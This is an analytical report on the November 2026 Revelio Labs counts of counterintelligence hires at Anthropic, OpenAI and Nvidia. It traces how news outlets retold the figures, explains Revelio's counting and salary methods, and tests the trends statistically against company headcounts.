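# Counterintelligence hiring and pay at Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia: the Revelio Labs figures of November 2026

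## What was reported, and by whom

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping spies, including their attempts to recruit an organisation's own people. Governments have long done this work, but AI companies took it up only recently. In November 2026 the news agency Reuters reported how many people three American companies had hired for it: Anthropic, which develops the Claude models; OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT; and Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use. The data came from Revelio Labs, which estimates who works where, mainly from public career profiles and job advertisements. Ma (2026) repeated the figures two days later in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, an article for the business magazine Fortune.

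| People hired for counterintelligence | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to about November 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

Ma puts most of the salaries at AI companies "like" these three between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, without giving a separate range for each company.

A dash means that neither Ma nor the later retellings give a number for that year, not that the number was zero. Nvidia may well have hired such people in 2024 and 2025, so the 16 alone doesn't show whether its hiring went up or down.

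The figures are the number of people hired each year, not headcounts. Anthropic's three figures add up to 56, but that is not the size of its team, because some of those hires may have left and people hired before 2024 may still work there. The last column covers less than eleven months.

### What counterintelligence covers

Someone who wants a company's secrets can break into its computers or approach its employees, and much of counterintelligence concerns the employees. Kumar (2026) writes in *ఏఐ కంపెనీల్లో వారికి 5 కోట్లు*, an article for the Telugu-language site Gulte, that the new staff look out for outsiders who befriend executives, or who strike up acquaintances in coffee shops and gyms, to collect secrets. They also assess the risk that somebody will blackmail an employee over a private matter. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma cites, adds that an approach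 rarely begins with a request for secrets and may instead begin with a business introduction or on a dating app.

The best-known recent allegation of spying concerns China, but *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), an account by the Indian news agency IANS of a New York Times investigation, also lists Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as possible sources of spies. The New York Times drew on court records and more than 20 interviews.

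Insider risk, a related term, is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages, whether willingly or under pressure. It includes an engineer who copies files to take to the next employer, even if no spy is involved. Counterintelligence covers a foreign agent's first attempts to court an executive, before anyone inside the company has done anything wrong. If the agent succeeds, the case falls under both terms.

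Threat intelligence is the study of hostile groups and their methods, so that defenders can recognise an attack. Much of it is technical and concerns hackers who never approach employees in person. It overlaps with counterintelligence when the hackers work for a state.

*年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, summarises two Anthropic job advertisements that illustrate the distinction. The threat-intelligence engineer tracks outside groups that attack AI labs and cloud servers, analyses their malware, and turns the findings into rules for detecting intrusions. The insider-risk investigator follows up alerts from the company's own systems and holds "sensitive interviews" with staff, but also has to work out whether anyone outside is targeting employees, which is counterintelligence work.

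News coverage blurs the terms further. Ma cites three job advertisements, taken from Reuters, as examples of the talent companies are still looking for: a senior global security investigator at OpenAI, with counterintelligence among the key skills; a threat-intelligence engineer at Anthropic; and an intelligence officer in Taiwan for ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. These are rather different jobs, so a count of people in "counterintelligence functions" could vary depending on which of them it includes. With totals as small as 16 or 22, a few borderline cases would make a noticeable difference.

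### What an AI company has to protect

The most valuable thing an AI developer could lose is probably its model weights. These are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. They are stored in computer files, so a thief who copies the files has the model without paying for the training, and can run it on other machines or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

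Training methods include the choice of data, the settings, the shortcuts that save computing time, and the knowledge of which experiments failed. No single file contains all of this, and researchers keep much of it in their heads. That is one reason a rival or a foreign intelligence service might prefer recruiting an employee to hacking a server, and why a company might want counterintelligence staff in addition to ordinary computer security.

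Nvidia's position is a little different because its chip designs are the obvious target. All three companies also have valuable information about what they will release and when, whom they want to hire, and what they pay.

Two incidents that Huxiu recounts suggest how much an intruder can get without reaching the model weights. In early 2023 a hacker entered an internal forum for OpenAI staff and took details of the company's AI designs from posts, but did not get into the systems that store and train the models. More recently the security firm Cathedral targeted other suppliers' software that Anthropic uses, as part of a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for weaknesses. In under 12 hours Cathedral's AI agent had reached meeting notes, staff pay, job offers and internal messages about the most advanced models. Anthropic said that the test touched only "limited" systems, and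 neither weights nor code. Both break-ins came from outside, so neither shows how often insiders hand over such material.

### From Revelio to Reuters to Fortune

Reuters published the figures on November 12, using data from Revelio Labs, under a headline that began "Help wanted: AI firms court ex-spies". Ma attributes the pay range to Revelio but the counts to Revelio data "compiled by" Reuters, so either organisation could have decided which jobs qualified as counterintelligence.

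Two recent cases explain the timing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had just lost his position as chief executive over an affair with a woman whom US agencies had reportedly identified as a Chinese intelligence asset. Business Standard's *US intelligence links Nvidia CEO contact to China spying concerns* (2026) carried the allegation on October 29, and both China and Huang dispute it. *Bodyguards aren't enough* (Tuddenham, 2026) linked the affair to a second case, in which the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer about a month before over a listening device in one of the company's conference rooms.

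Kumar published the first retelling within a day or so, on November 13, before Fortune. The article gives the pay range but none of the counts, and names neither Reuters nor Revelio. It very likely draws on the Reuters story, because both mention the former intelligence officials who advise Anthropic, the one on OpenAI's board, and a vacancy at ASML.

Ma followed on November 14 with an article that gave the counts, linked to Reuters and added some of Fortune's own material, including O'Neill's remarks. Most people who saw the numbers in English outside Reuters probably saw them in this article or in something derived from it.

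Huxiu's article, which appeared on November 23, is a reprint from 字母AI, an account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. It credits the counts to Revelio without mentioning Reuters. It also credits a Revelio "report" with the observation that such hiring at leading AI companies is recent. Ma has a similar remark but mentions no report, so the Chinese writer may have presented a comment made to Reuters as a publication.

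The articles that give counts all give the same ones, but this is weak support because all the articles are copies of a single compilation. If Revelio or Reuters misclassified the jobs, every later version contains the same mistake.

Two other articles from the same fortnight cover the movement of people from intelligence services to AI companies, but neither provides a second count of counterintelligence hires that could confirm the Revelio figures. Intelligence Online, a French trade publication on spying, describes the AI sector's rush for intelligence veterans in *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026). Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) relays reporting by the Financial Times.

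### What changed in the retelling

The most important change is in Fortune's headline, which says companies "pay former spooks $500,000 to protect trade secrets". Ma's own text more carefully describes employees hired "for counterintelligence functions", which covers their current work but leaves open what they did before. Some of them surely did come from intelligence services. But according to Huxiu's summary of a job advertisement, OpenAI wanted a senior investigator with a degree in a field such as criminal justice or cybersecurity and eight years of experience in investigations, which could include digital forensics or supply-chain security. A former police detective or a corporate investigator with the right clearance could fill that post and would belong in the count.

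Some former intelligence officers at AI companies also do no counterintelligence work. Intelligence Online links the demand for intelligence veterans to contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which it presents as a lifeline for AI giants with unsteady share prices. A former officer hired to win such contracts is a "former spook" on an AI payroll but does not work in counterintelligence. The famous people named in Ma's article should not be taken as examples of the 33 or the 22 either. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, sit on an advisory council at Anthropic. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board.

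The shift to writing about former spies began before Fortune's article. Reuters had already used "ex-spies" in its headline, though with the verb "court", which does not imply that the companies had hired them. Kumar also wrote of money spent on former spies. Fortune's page also has a milder title in its code, which browsers display, in which companies "hire to protect secrets".

The $500,000 figure is the top of the range within which most salaries fall, but the headline presents it as something like the going rate. Kumar's headline gives an even higher figure, five crore rupees (a crore is ten million), although the article converts the top of the range to 4.5 crore.

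Huxiu introduced more errors than the others. The summary box at the top of its article dates Anthropic's nine hires to 2023, which spreads the company's growth over three years instead of two. The body dates them to "the year before last", which is 2024 and agrees with Ma. The box also gives top pay as $4 million in a line about the surge in hiring. In the body, that figure applies only to heads of corporate security and includes shares.

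The Chinese article translates counterintelligence as 反内鬼, roughly "anti-mole", from a word for a traitor within a group. This narrows the subject to insiders, and as a result the article describes Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, which studies outside attackers, as mole-hunters. The article's word for the counts, 招聘, can mean either people hired or jobs advertised, so a Chinese reader could take the 33 for vacancies.

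The reports are least consistent in how they quote Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security consultancy. He told Reuters that demand "outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience". Huxiu has him saying that OpenAI and Anthropic still cannot find anyone, although a few lines earlier it reports that they had found 55 people between them this year. In Ma's article, the quotation begins differently, with "The AI firms have snapped up a lot of security talent."

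## How Revelio Labs counts hires

Revelio Labs, the source of all the published counts, sells workforce data to customers including investors, HR teams, academics and governments, according to its *Company Overview*. Its *FAQs* lists the company's data sources as online professional profiles, employee reviews, job advertisements and the layoff notices that US law requires of larger employers, but does not list payroll records. WRDS's *Revelio Labs*, a catalogue page for university researchers, puts the database at more than 1.1 billion profiles.

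Revelio has published much about its general methods but apparently nothing about this particular count. The steps below are its usual ones, and it may have skipped some of them for the Reuters figures.

### From a profile to a hire

Revelio's work histories come from LinkedIn, according to *Consuming Values* (2026), an academic paper that uses them. If an investigator leaves a bank for Anthropic, Revelio doesn't see the move at once. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), which covers the company's monthly figures for the US labour market, gives two causes of delay. People are slow to update their profiles, and Revelio's suppliers copy each profile only from time to time.

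Revelio then merges duplicate profiles and removes fake ones. It sorts profiles into small groups by attributes such as name, education and work history, compares the pairs within each group, and merges any pair that is similar enough. To find fakes, it looks for signs such as few connections for the person's seniority, missing dates or a long-inactive account. Someone who recently left an intelligence service could easily show all three, so the filter may wrongly remove some of the people this count is about. Revelio gives no error rate for the filter.

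Revelio next matches each job to an employer, linking the different ways people write a company's name to one identifier. It also counts subsidiaries as part of their parent company, even for the years before the parent bought them. Staff of the grocery chain Whole Foods, for example, count as Amazon's from 2008, although Amazon bought it only in 2017. By this rule, a security specialist who joined a start-up in 2025 would count as a 2025 hire of an AI company that bought the start-up in 2026. Otherwise, the matching probably causes little error for these three companies, because their names are distinctive.

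Sorting jobs into roles matters much more. Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* explains that the company starts from the duties people describe on their profiles and employers list in job advertisements. A model turns each job title into a set of numbers, placing titles with similar duties close together, and then groups neighbouring titles into roles. The finest level has 17,000 roles, which Revelio combines step by step into 10 broad categories.

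To classify an employee's job, the model also uses the person's skills, earlier job titles and personal connections. In Revelio's example, it may class an employee whose title is just "manager" as a technical manager because of past work in software development. It could likewise class a "manager" at Anthropic as a counterintelligence employee because of twenty years in FBI counterintelligence, whatever the new job involves.

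Finally, Revelio decides whether the new job is a hire. In its US statistics, it counts people who join from outside the company, such as the investigator from the bank, but not people who change jobs within it. If Anthropic retrained five of its own security engineers to investigate insiders, its team would grow by five, but Revelio would count no hires.

### Weights and late updates

Not everybody has an online profile, so Revelio gives each profile a weight. If an engineer in the United States has a 90% chance of having one, Revelio counts each engineer it finds as 1.1 people (1 divided by 0.9). A nurse in Germany with a 25% chance counts as 4. Revelio works out these chances by comparing its own totals for each occupation and country with government statistics. For its US figures, it also adjusts company by company, using outside sources such as the annual reports of listed firms. Nvidia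 has filed such reports for decades, but Revelio has much less to calibrate against for a younger company.

Another model corrects for late updates. It compares old snapshots of a company's workforce with later ones to estimate how many joiners typically appear late, and adds the expected number to the counts for recent months.

Both corrections produce fractions, so monthly hires in Revelio's standard company data are decimals. The published counts of 9, 14, 33, 22 and 16 are whole numbers. Someone may have rounded them, or may have counted people in the individual records, in which case neither correction applies. Revelio sells both kinds of data, and *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025), an academic paper, uses a table of monthly flows for each company and a table of individual positions. A count from individual records seems likelier for a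 category as narrow as counterintelligence, though this is a guess.

The period covered by the 2026 counts is also uncertain. Clients on the standard schedule receive each month's data on the 15th of the following month. Reuters published on November 12, three days before the October data was due, so the last complete month in the standard data would have been September. The 2026 counts may therefore cover nine months instead of more than ten. However, Revelio offers weekly or daily updates for some products and could have prepared a more recent extract for Reuters.

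### Job advertisements

Revelio processes job advertisements separately. It collects them from company career pages, job boards and staffing firms, and the same vacancy often appears in several places. It treats two advertisements as duplicates if they match on role, employer and city, were online at about the same time, and have wording that is more than 80% similar. If a company advertised two identical jobs separately in the same city at about the same time, Revelio would probably count them as one.

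Some job advertisements never lead to a hire, so Revelio uses the past record of the company, the role and the place to predict how many hires each will produce. The "33 hires" could therefore in principle be a forecast from advertisements. Ma's wording, that Anthropic "has hired" 33 employees, suggests the figure was counted from profiles, but neither Ma nor Revelio confirms this.

### How Revelio estimates salaries

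The pay range comes from a different part of the database. People rarely put their salary on a public profile, so Revelio uses a model to predict one for each position from the job title, seniority, employer, location, time at the company and year. It trained the model on pay data from visa applications, self-reported salaries and job advertisements. If it has no salaries for a company, it infers them from companies that the company's workers come from and move to. A second model estimates total compensation, which includes bonuses and shares, as a multiple of base salary.

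Researchers who use the data are wary of these salaries. *Human Capital in Context* (2026), a study of how long workers stay with employers, uses them only to check its results because they are modelled, not observed. *Remote work expands pathways to upward career mobility* (2026) describes the method as a regression on occupation, seniority, employer and country. Such a model estimates what a position typically pays. If two investigators of the same rank join the same company, it will estimate much the same salary for both, even if one negotiated far more.

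The visa data probably includes few people with counterintelligence backgrounds, because US security clearances generally go only to citizens, who don't apply for work visas. For these staff, the model would have to rely on job advertisements and on salaries from similar occupations.

The range of $200,000 to $500,000 may not be based on predicted salaries. Ma attributes it to Revelio without giving the method, and it could equally come from advertised pay bands. In its monthly US statistics, Revelio Labs uses advertised base salaries and takes the midpoint of each band, so a post offering $200,000 to $500,000 is counted as $350,000. Only 37% of US advertisements in its data give a salary. Revelio treats the advertised figure as a "useful lower bound" because people often negotiate more. If the reported range comes from advertisements, it almost certainly leaves out shares, which can be a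 large part of pay at these companies.

### What counts as counterintelligence

A search found no published definition of "counterintelligence functions". Ma uses the phrase without explaining it, Huxiu's article doesn't define it either, and Revelio's documentation doesn't mention counterintelligence. The company's free monthly statistics can't have supplied the count, because they divide jobs into very broad occupational groups. Revelio also creates custom job categories on request, and Reuters or Revelio may have built one for this story.

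Counting counterintelligence hires requires a rule for who qualifies. At least four rules are plausible, and each would include a different set of people.

| Possible rule | Whom it would include | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The job title contains "counterintelligence" | Staff whose employer uses the word openly | Most investigators and insider-risk staff, who have other titles |
| The profile lists counterintelligence as a skill | Former intelligence officers in any job, including sales to government | Staff who list no skills or leave this one out |
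| The described duties resemble counterintelligence | Investigators and analysts under any title, and probably many threat-intelligence staff | Staff who describe their job in a line or not at all |
| An earlier employer was an intelligence or security service | Former CIA, FBI or NSA staff, whatever they do now | Investigators from the police, banks or corporate security |

Revelio Labs seems unlikely to have counted only people with "counterintelligence" in their job titles. None of the three vacancies Ma mentions has the word in its title, although OpenAI lists it as a key skill for its investigator. A rule that misses the story's own examples probably wouldn't have found 33 people at Anthropic. A looser rule based on skills, duties or some mixture seems more probable, and the looser the rule, the more threat-intelligence staff it includes.

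The choice could change the ranking. If, hypothetically, 10 of Anthropic's 33 hires were threat-intelligence staff who study how customers misuse its models, excluding them would reduce its count to 23, against 22 at OpenAI. Such staff may well deal with hostile states, but they don't protect Anthropic's secrets from spies. OpenAI may have hired similar people, in which case its count would fall too.

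The number 10 is invented, but Anthropic does recruit people to police misuse. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes several openings in July for "enforcement analysts", whose job is to stop people from using the company's models to build weapons, run scams or commit cybercrime. Anthropic wanted candidates who could think like an attacker, and offered pay in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. This pay is well within the range reported for counterintelligence, so filtering by salary wouldn't separate the two groups.

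Revelio Labs periodically revises its list of roles, and a change in how hires are classified between years would also distort the trend. The revisions don't matter if Reuters obtained all three years in one extract, because every year would then be classified with the same version of the list. If the 2024 figure came from an older extract, some of the growth could be due to reclassification.

### Which way the errors run

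Security staff who keep no public profile make the count too low. People who have spent a career in intelligence are used to not advertising it, and a company that fears spies has good reason to keep its investigators off LinkedIn, where a foreign service could look them up. Revelio's weights repair this only in part, because they reflect how visible a whole occupation is. Suppose that Revelio finds 30 counterintelligence hires and gives each a weight of 1.1, which makes 33. If only half of such people really have a profile, the true number is 60. (These numbers are also invented.)

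Late updates make the count too low as well, and nearly all of that error falls on 2026. Somebody who joined Anthropic in 2024 has had two years to update their profile, while somebody who joined in October 2026 may not have done so yet. So if late updates were the only problem, hiring would have grown faster than the figures show. Revelio's correction helps only if Reuters used the adjusted company totals. Even then, the model is fitted to a company's past hiring, and 9 hires one year and 14 the next aren't much data to fit it to.

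Broad job titles push the count up, because an "intelligence analyst" may study competitors' products and an "investigator" may handle harassment complaints or fraud. This error can also exaggerate growth. If a company is hiring more security staff of every kind, a loose rule for classifying jobs will show a surge in counterintelligence even if the number of people who look for spies has barely changed. Of the errors here, this one is most likely to make the totals much too high, and outsiders can't tell how large it is without knowing the rule.

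Revelio Labs includes contingent workers, such as agency staff, in its company headcounts, but it leaves freelancers and the self-employed out of its US statistics. Whether a contractor counts as a company's hire probably depends largely on which employer the contractor lists. Someone who lists OpenAI may well count as an OpenAI hire, while someone who lists an agency will count as the agency's. Outside firms' staff are not counted, so a company that bought all its counterintelligence from a consultancy would show no counterintelligence hires.

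### Comparisons with official statistics

Revelio's data holds up fairly well for the US economy as a whole. Its US sample has about 104 million profiles, or 65% of the workforce. Revelio Labs compared its monthly changes in employment with those in the government's survey of employers. It reports a correlation of 0.74 in one passage and 0.80 in another, without explaining the difference (1 would mean the two series move in perfect step). The correlation with the government's survey of households is much weaker, at 0.29 or 0.35, but the two official surveys correlate at only 0.31 with each other.

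Revelio's hiring rate and the official rate both fell by roughly 30% between January 2022 and mid-2025, but Revelio's was lower throughout. Revelio says this is mainly because the official survey includes seasonal and temporary jobs and moves between sites of the same firm, whereas profiles mostly show permanent professional posts. Official hiring has been roughly stable since mid-2024, while Revelio's measure kept falling through 2025. Revelio's data on advertised salaries has a correlation of 0.91 with official earnings, but that figure is for averages across the whole economy.

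Some of the agreement on employment comes from Revelio's use of government statistics to set its weights. The economist Claudia Macaluso notes in the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026) that many private estimates depend on official data in this way. Macaluso also gives the example of September 2025, when two private sources disagreed about whether US employment rose or fell. Revelio estimated a gain of 60,000 jobs, while the payroll company ADP reported a loss of 32,000.

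Even when totals agree, the mix of people can be skewed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) compares the graduates in Revelio's data with those in a US government survey. Revelio's data typically includes too many graduates in business or communications and too few in engineering or education. This might slightly lower the count of technical security staff, though the study doesn't cover security jobs.

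There seems to be no published test of Revelio's hiring counts for one narrow occupation at one company, which is what the counterintelligence figures would need. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses Revelio's hiring figures for 5,414 firms to study how an AI coding assistant changed recruitment. Before the assistant came out, those firms hired an average of about 55 technical workers each per quarter. Random errors in the data largely cancel out across that many firms, but they are much less likely to do so in a count of 33 people at one company.

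## Hires at the three companies compared

Anthropic hired 14 people for counterintelligence in 2025, 56% more than the 9 it hired in 2024. In 2026 it had hired 33 by about November 12, 136% more than in all of 2025. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, a rise of 144%.

These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers are small. One more hire at OpenAI in 2025 would have cut its rise from 144% to 120%, below Anthropic's, so OpenAI's higher growth rate means very little. Anthropic's yearly total rose by 19 hires and OpenAI's by 13.

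### 2026 as a full year

The percentages also compare all of 2025 with only part of 2026. November 12 is the 316th day of the year, so multiplying the 2026 counts by 365/316 gives rough full-year estimates of 38 hires at Anthropic, 25 at OpenAI and 18 at Nvidia. By these estimates, hires rose from 2025 to 2026 by about 170% at Anthropic and 180% at OpenAI.

The estimates of 38, 25 and 18 assume that the companies keep hiring at the same pace through December and that the counts are complete up to the day Reuters published them. Hiring may slow over the holidays, or the recent spying cases may speed it up. If the data ends on September 30, as Revelio's usual delivery schedule suggests, the same method gives about 44, 29 and 21. People who update their profiles late would push the true totals up further. The original estimates are therefore probably more likely to be too low than too high,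 though outsiders can't work out by how much.

### How much could be chance

If a company hires for a type of job at a steady underlying rate, and each hire is independent of the others, the number of hires will still vary from year to year. Statisticians call such a number a Poisson count. It typically varies by about the square root of its average, so a company that averages 16 hires a year would make between 12 and 20 in most years.

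A simple test of whether two Poisson counts differ by more than this is to divide the gap between them by the square root of their sum. For Anthropic's 33 and 14, the gap is 19 and the square root of 47 is about 6.9, which gives a score of 2.8. If the underlying rates are equal, scores above 2 are rare and scores around 1 are common. The last column below gives the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two rates are equal, adjusted for hires being whole numbers.

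| Comparison | Counts | Score | Chance if the rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 and 2025 | 33 and 14 | 2.8 | 1% |
| OpenAI, 2026 and 2025 | 22 and 9 | 2.3 | 3% |
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2024 | 14 and 9 | 1.0 | 40% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | 33 and 22 | 1.5 | 18% |
| OpenAI and Nvidia, 2026 | 22 and 16 | 1.0 | 42% |
| Anthropic and Nvidia, 2026 | 33 and 16 | 2.4 | 2% |

The rises in 2026 are therefore clearer than the ranking. Both companies very likely sped up their hiring, and the evidence for this is slightly stronger than the scores in the table, because the 2026 counts cover a shorter period than the 2025 ones. But a gap like the one between Anthropic and OpenAI would occur by chance about one time in six, and OpenAI and Nvidia are almost equally likely to belong in either order. Anthropic's rise from 9 to 14 in 2025, which makes its growth look like a steady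 three-year climb, could easily be chance too.

Even where hiring clearly rose, the counts are too small to show precisely by how much. Anthropic's underlying hiring rate could plausibly have grown by a factor of 1.3 to 4.4 between 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI's by a factor of 1.1 to 5.3.

This test calls for caution because it was designed for samples and random events, while the counts are meant to include every hire. If the counts are right, Anthropic hired more people than OpenAI, and no test is needed to establish that. The test can help show whether the gap reflects a lasting difference between the companies or chance variation in a single year.

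Hires also aren't independent. A company setting up an investigations team may fill six posts in a quarter, and a new manager may bring in former colleagues. This clustering makes yearly totals vary more than a Poisson count would, so the true scores are probably lower than those in the table. A fixed hiring budget would make the totals vary less, but new teams in fast-growing companies seldom keep to one. Reuters may also have looked at more companies than it wrote about and picked those with striking numbers, in which case the percentages in the last column are too small.

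The test also doesn't account for people whom Revelio wrongly counted or missed. The ranking is sensitive to these errors too. If Revelio wrongly included six people at Anthropic and missed five at OpenAI, both companies hired 27. The rise at Anthropic is less sensitive. For it to disappear, 19 of the 33 hires counted in 2026 would have to be mistakes, and none of the 14 counted the year before. That could happen only if errors became far more common in 2026, for example because a loose rule picked up many other security hires.

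### How many people the companies employ

A company with 42,000 employees would normally hire more of almost every kind of specialist than one with 5,000, so the counts need to be considered relative to company size.

The best figures for Anthropic come from its own *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, before selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing puts the workforce at roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. The first figure fits what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024, that the team had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year. Contrary Research quotes him in a profile of the company.

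Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) puts the company's headcount at 1,341 at the end of 2024, 43% more than the filing. Part of the excess may be contractors, whom Revelio includes in company headcounts. Its figure of 4,747 for June 2026 is much more consistent with 5,300 three months later. The page places 133 Anthropic employees in Sub-Saharan Africa, with a median salary of $14,000, against $222,000 in North America. Some of them may be contractors, or people who name Anthropic on their profiles but aren't on its staff.

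EconoTimes gives no figure for the end of 2025. If Anthropic grew by a constant percentage each month between the two dates in the filing, it had about 2,500 employees by then. Revelio's estimate is 3,134, which is probably too high given how far it overshot a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) allows a rough check, because it reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months. If that was true at the end of September, half of the 5,300 employees, or 2,650, were already there at the start of the year. The headcount then would be somewhat higher, because some people who were there in January will have left since. Kedrosky based his estimate partly on the company's growth, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

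OpenAI's headcount is harder to establish. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report in March about the company's hiring plans. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Headcount* (2026), which checks claims against news articles, puts the headcount at 4,500 at the time, with 8,000 planned by the end of 2026. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart for the technology news site The Information, still listed roughly 4,500 employees in July. Either OpenAI was well behind its plan by then, or the chart's figure was out of date.

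Revelio's figure is again much higher. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) puts the total at 10,021 in June 2026 and classes the organisation as a financial services company. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that market research firms often report more employees than the press does, and adds that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has cautioned against the higher numbers for OpenAI. The press figures seem safer to use.

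Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* (2025) lists a second OpenAI entity with 464 employees. If Reuters' count used only one of the two records, it could have missed some of OpenAI's counterintelligence hires.

Nvidia's headcount is the least uncertain of the three. Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) lists 29,600 employees in January 2024, 36,000 in January 2025 and 42,000 on January 25, 2026. These dates are when Nvidia's financial years end, so the figures probably come from its annual reports. Fortune's company profile (2026) also gives 42,000. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does NVIDIA have?* (2026) gives 47,771 for June, up 19.8% in a year, so at least some of the difference from January is real growth.

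### Hires per 1,000 employees

| Company and year | Headcount | Counterintelligence hires | Hires per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 940 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 2,500 to 3,100 | 14 | 4.5 to 5.6 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 5,300 | 33 | 6.2 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 4,500 or fewer | 9 | 2.0 or more |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 4,500 to 8,000 | 22 | 2.8 to 4.9 |
| Nvidia, 2026 | 42,000 | 16 | 0.4 |

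OpenAI's 2025 headcount is the press figure for March 2026, on the assumption that the company was no larger a few months earlier. Nvidia's January figure is slightly out of date, but using Revelio's 47,771 instead would only lower the rate from 0.38 to 0.33.

Nvidia falls far behind the other two companies when hires are adjusted for company size. Anthropic hired about 16 times as many counterintelligence staff per employee as Nvidia, which would have needed about 260 hires to match that rate. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, because Nvidia has 89% of the two companies' combined workforce and at equal rates would have made about 44 of their 49 hires instead of 16. Nvidia's third place behind OpenAI could easily have been due to chance before the adjustment, but it is the most certain part of the adjusted ranking.

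Whether Anthropic really hires at a higher rate than OpenAI depends on OpenAI's headcount. If OpenAI has 8,000 employees, its rate is less than half of Anthropic's, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If it has 4,500, its rate is 4.9 compared with Anthropic's 6.2, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Rates per employee probably exaggerate Nvidia's lag, however. A company with one set of secrets may need much the same core counterintelligence team whether it has 5,000 employees or 40,000, so a smaller company will tend to show a higher rate. Nvidia also passed 22,000 employees by early 2022 and may well have had people doing this work before 2026, whereas Anthropic had to build its team almost from nothing. A company with an established team mainly replaces people who leave, so its yearly hires will look low.

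A fairer comparison divides each company's counterintelligence hires by its total hires. None of the three has published its total for 2026, and Revelio provides Anthropic's hiring and attrition rates only to paying customers. Growth in headcount can stand in for total hires, but it leaves out people who replaced leavers, so the resulting shares are somewhat too high. Anthropic grew by about 2,800 people in the first nine months of 2026, assuming it started the year with 2,500, and its 33 counterintelligence hires are about 1.2% of that growth. Nvidia has lately grown by 6,000 to 8,000 people a year, and its estimated 18 counterintelligence hires for the full year are 0.2% to 0.3% of that. By this measure, Anthropic's share is about four to six times Nvidia's, rather than 16 times. OpenAI's 22 hires would be about 0.6% of the 3,500 people it planned to add between March and December, but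 this estimate is weak because the plan may have slipped and some of the 22 joined before March.

### Whether Anthropic's hiring outpaced its growth

Anthropic was hiring more people of every kind in 2026, so its counterintelligence hires would have gone up even without extra attention to the subject. How much of the rise this explains depends on the measure of growth. The last column of the table below shows how many counterintelligence hires Anthropic would have made by November 12 if those hires had kept pace with each measure since 2025.

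| Measure of Anthropic's growth | Per month, 2025 | Per month, 2026 | Expected counterintelligence hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added employees, from the filing and the estimate of 2,500 | 130 | 311 | 29 |
| Added employees, from Revelio's headcounts | 149 | 269 | 22 |
| New job advertisements, from Revelio | 197 | 422 | 26 |

Both of Revelio's 2026 rates cover only the first half of the year, so the last two rows assume that Anthropic kept the same pace afterwards.

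Anthropic made 33 such hires, slightly more than any of these measures predicts. Growth alone would account for 8 to 15 of the 19 extra hires, and the remainder is small enough to be chance. After adjusting for growth, the score for Anthropic's rise drops from 2.8 to between 0.4 and 1.3. If the count of 33 stops at the end of September, the expected numbers fall by about a seventh, and the case for a real shift is a bit stronger but still not strong.

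Anthropic's counterintelligence hiring clearly rose, but it isn't clear that it rose faster than hiring in general. Including 2024 weakens the case further. The nine counterintelligence hires that year were about 1.4% of the roughly 650 people Anthropic added, on Amodei's figures. The share fell to about 0.9% in 2025, because the company's growth more than doubled while counterintelligence hiring rose by only 56%, and then partly recovered to 1.2% in 2026. With only nine hires in the first year, even this pattern is uncertain, but it doesn't look as if Anthropic suddenly became concerned about spies in 2026.

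Anthropic is 5.6 times as large as it was at the end of 2024, so it would have hired many more investigators in any case. The headline figures of 9, 14 and 33 therefore do not by themselves show that the company has become much more worried about spying, though it may have, and the spying cases of the autumn give it reasons to be.

OpenAI's rise may also reflect the company's overall growth, and there is less data to test this. If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the start of 2026 and reaches 8,000 by the end, its workforce will have grown by 78%, while its counterintelligence hires had already risen by 144% by November. This suggests that growth alone doesn't explain the rise, but a company's hiring can rise much faster than its headcount, as Anthropic's did, and OpenAI's total hiring in 2025 isn't public.

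### Trends, team sizes and protection

Nvidia's trend is unknown because there are no counts for earlier years. Ma writes that Nvidia hired the 16 "despite" bad publicity, but that publicity began only on the weekend of November 7, a few days before Reuters published the figures. Most of the 16 had probably joined by then, so the number can't show much about how the company responded.

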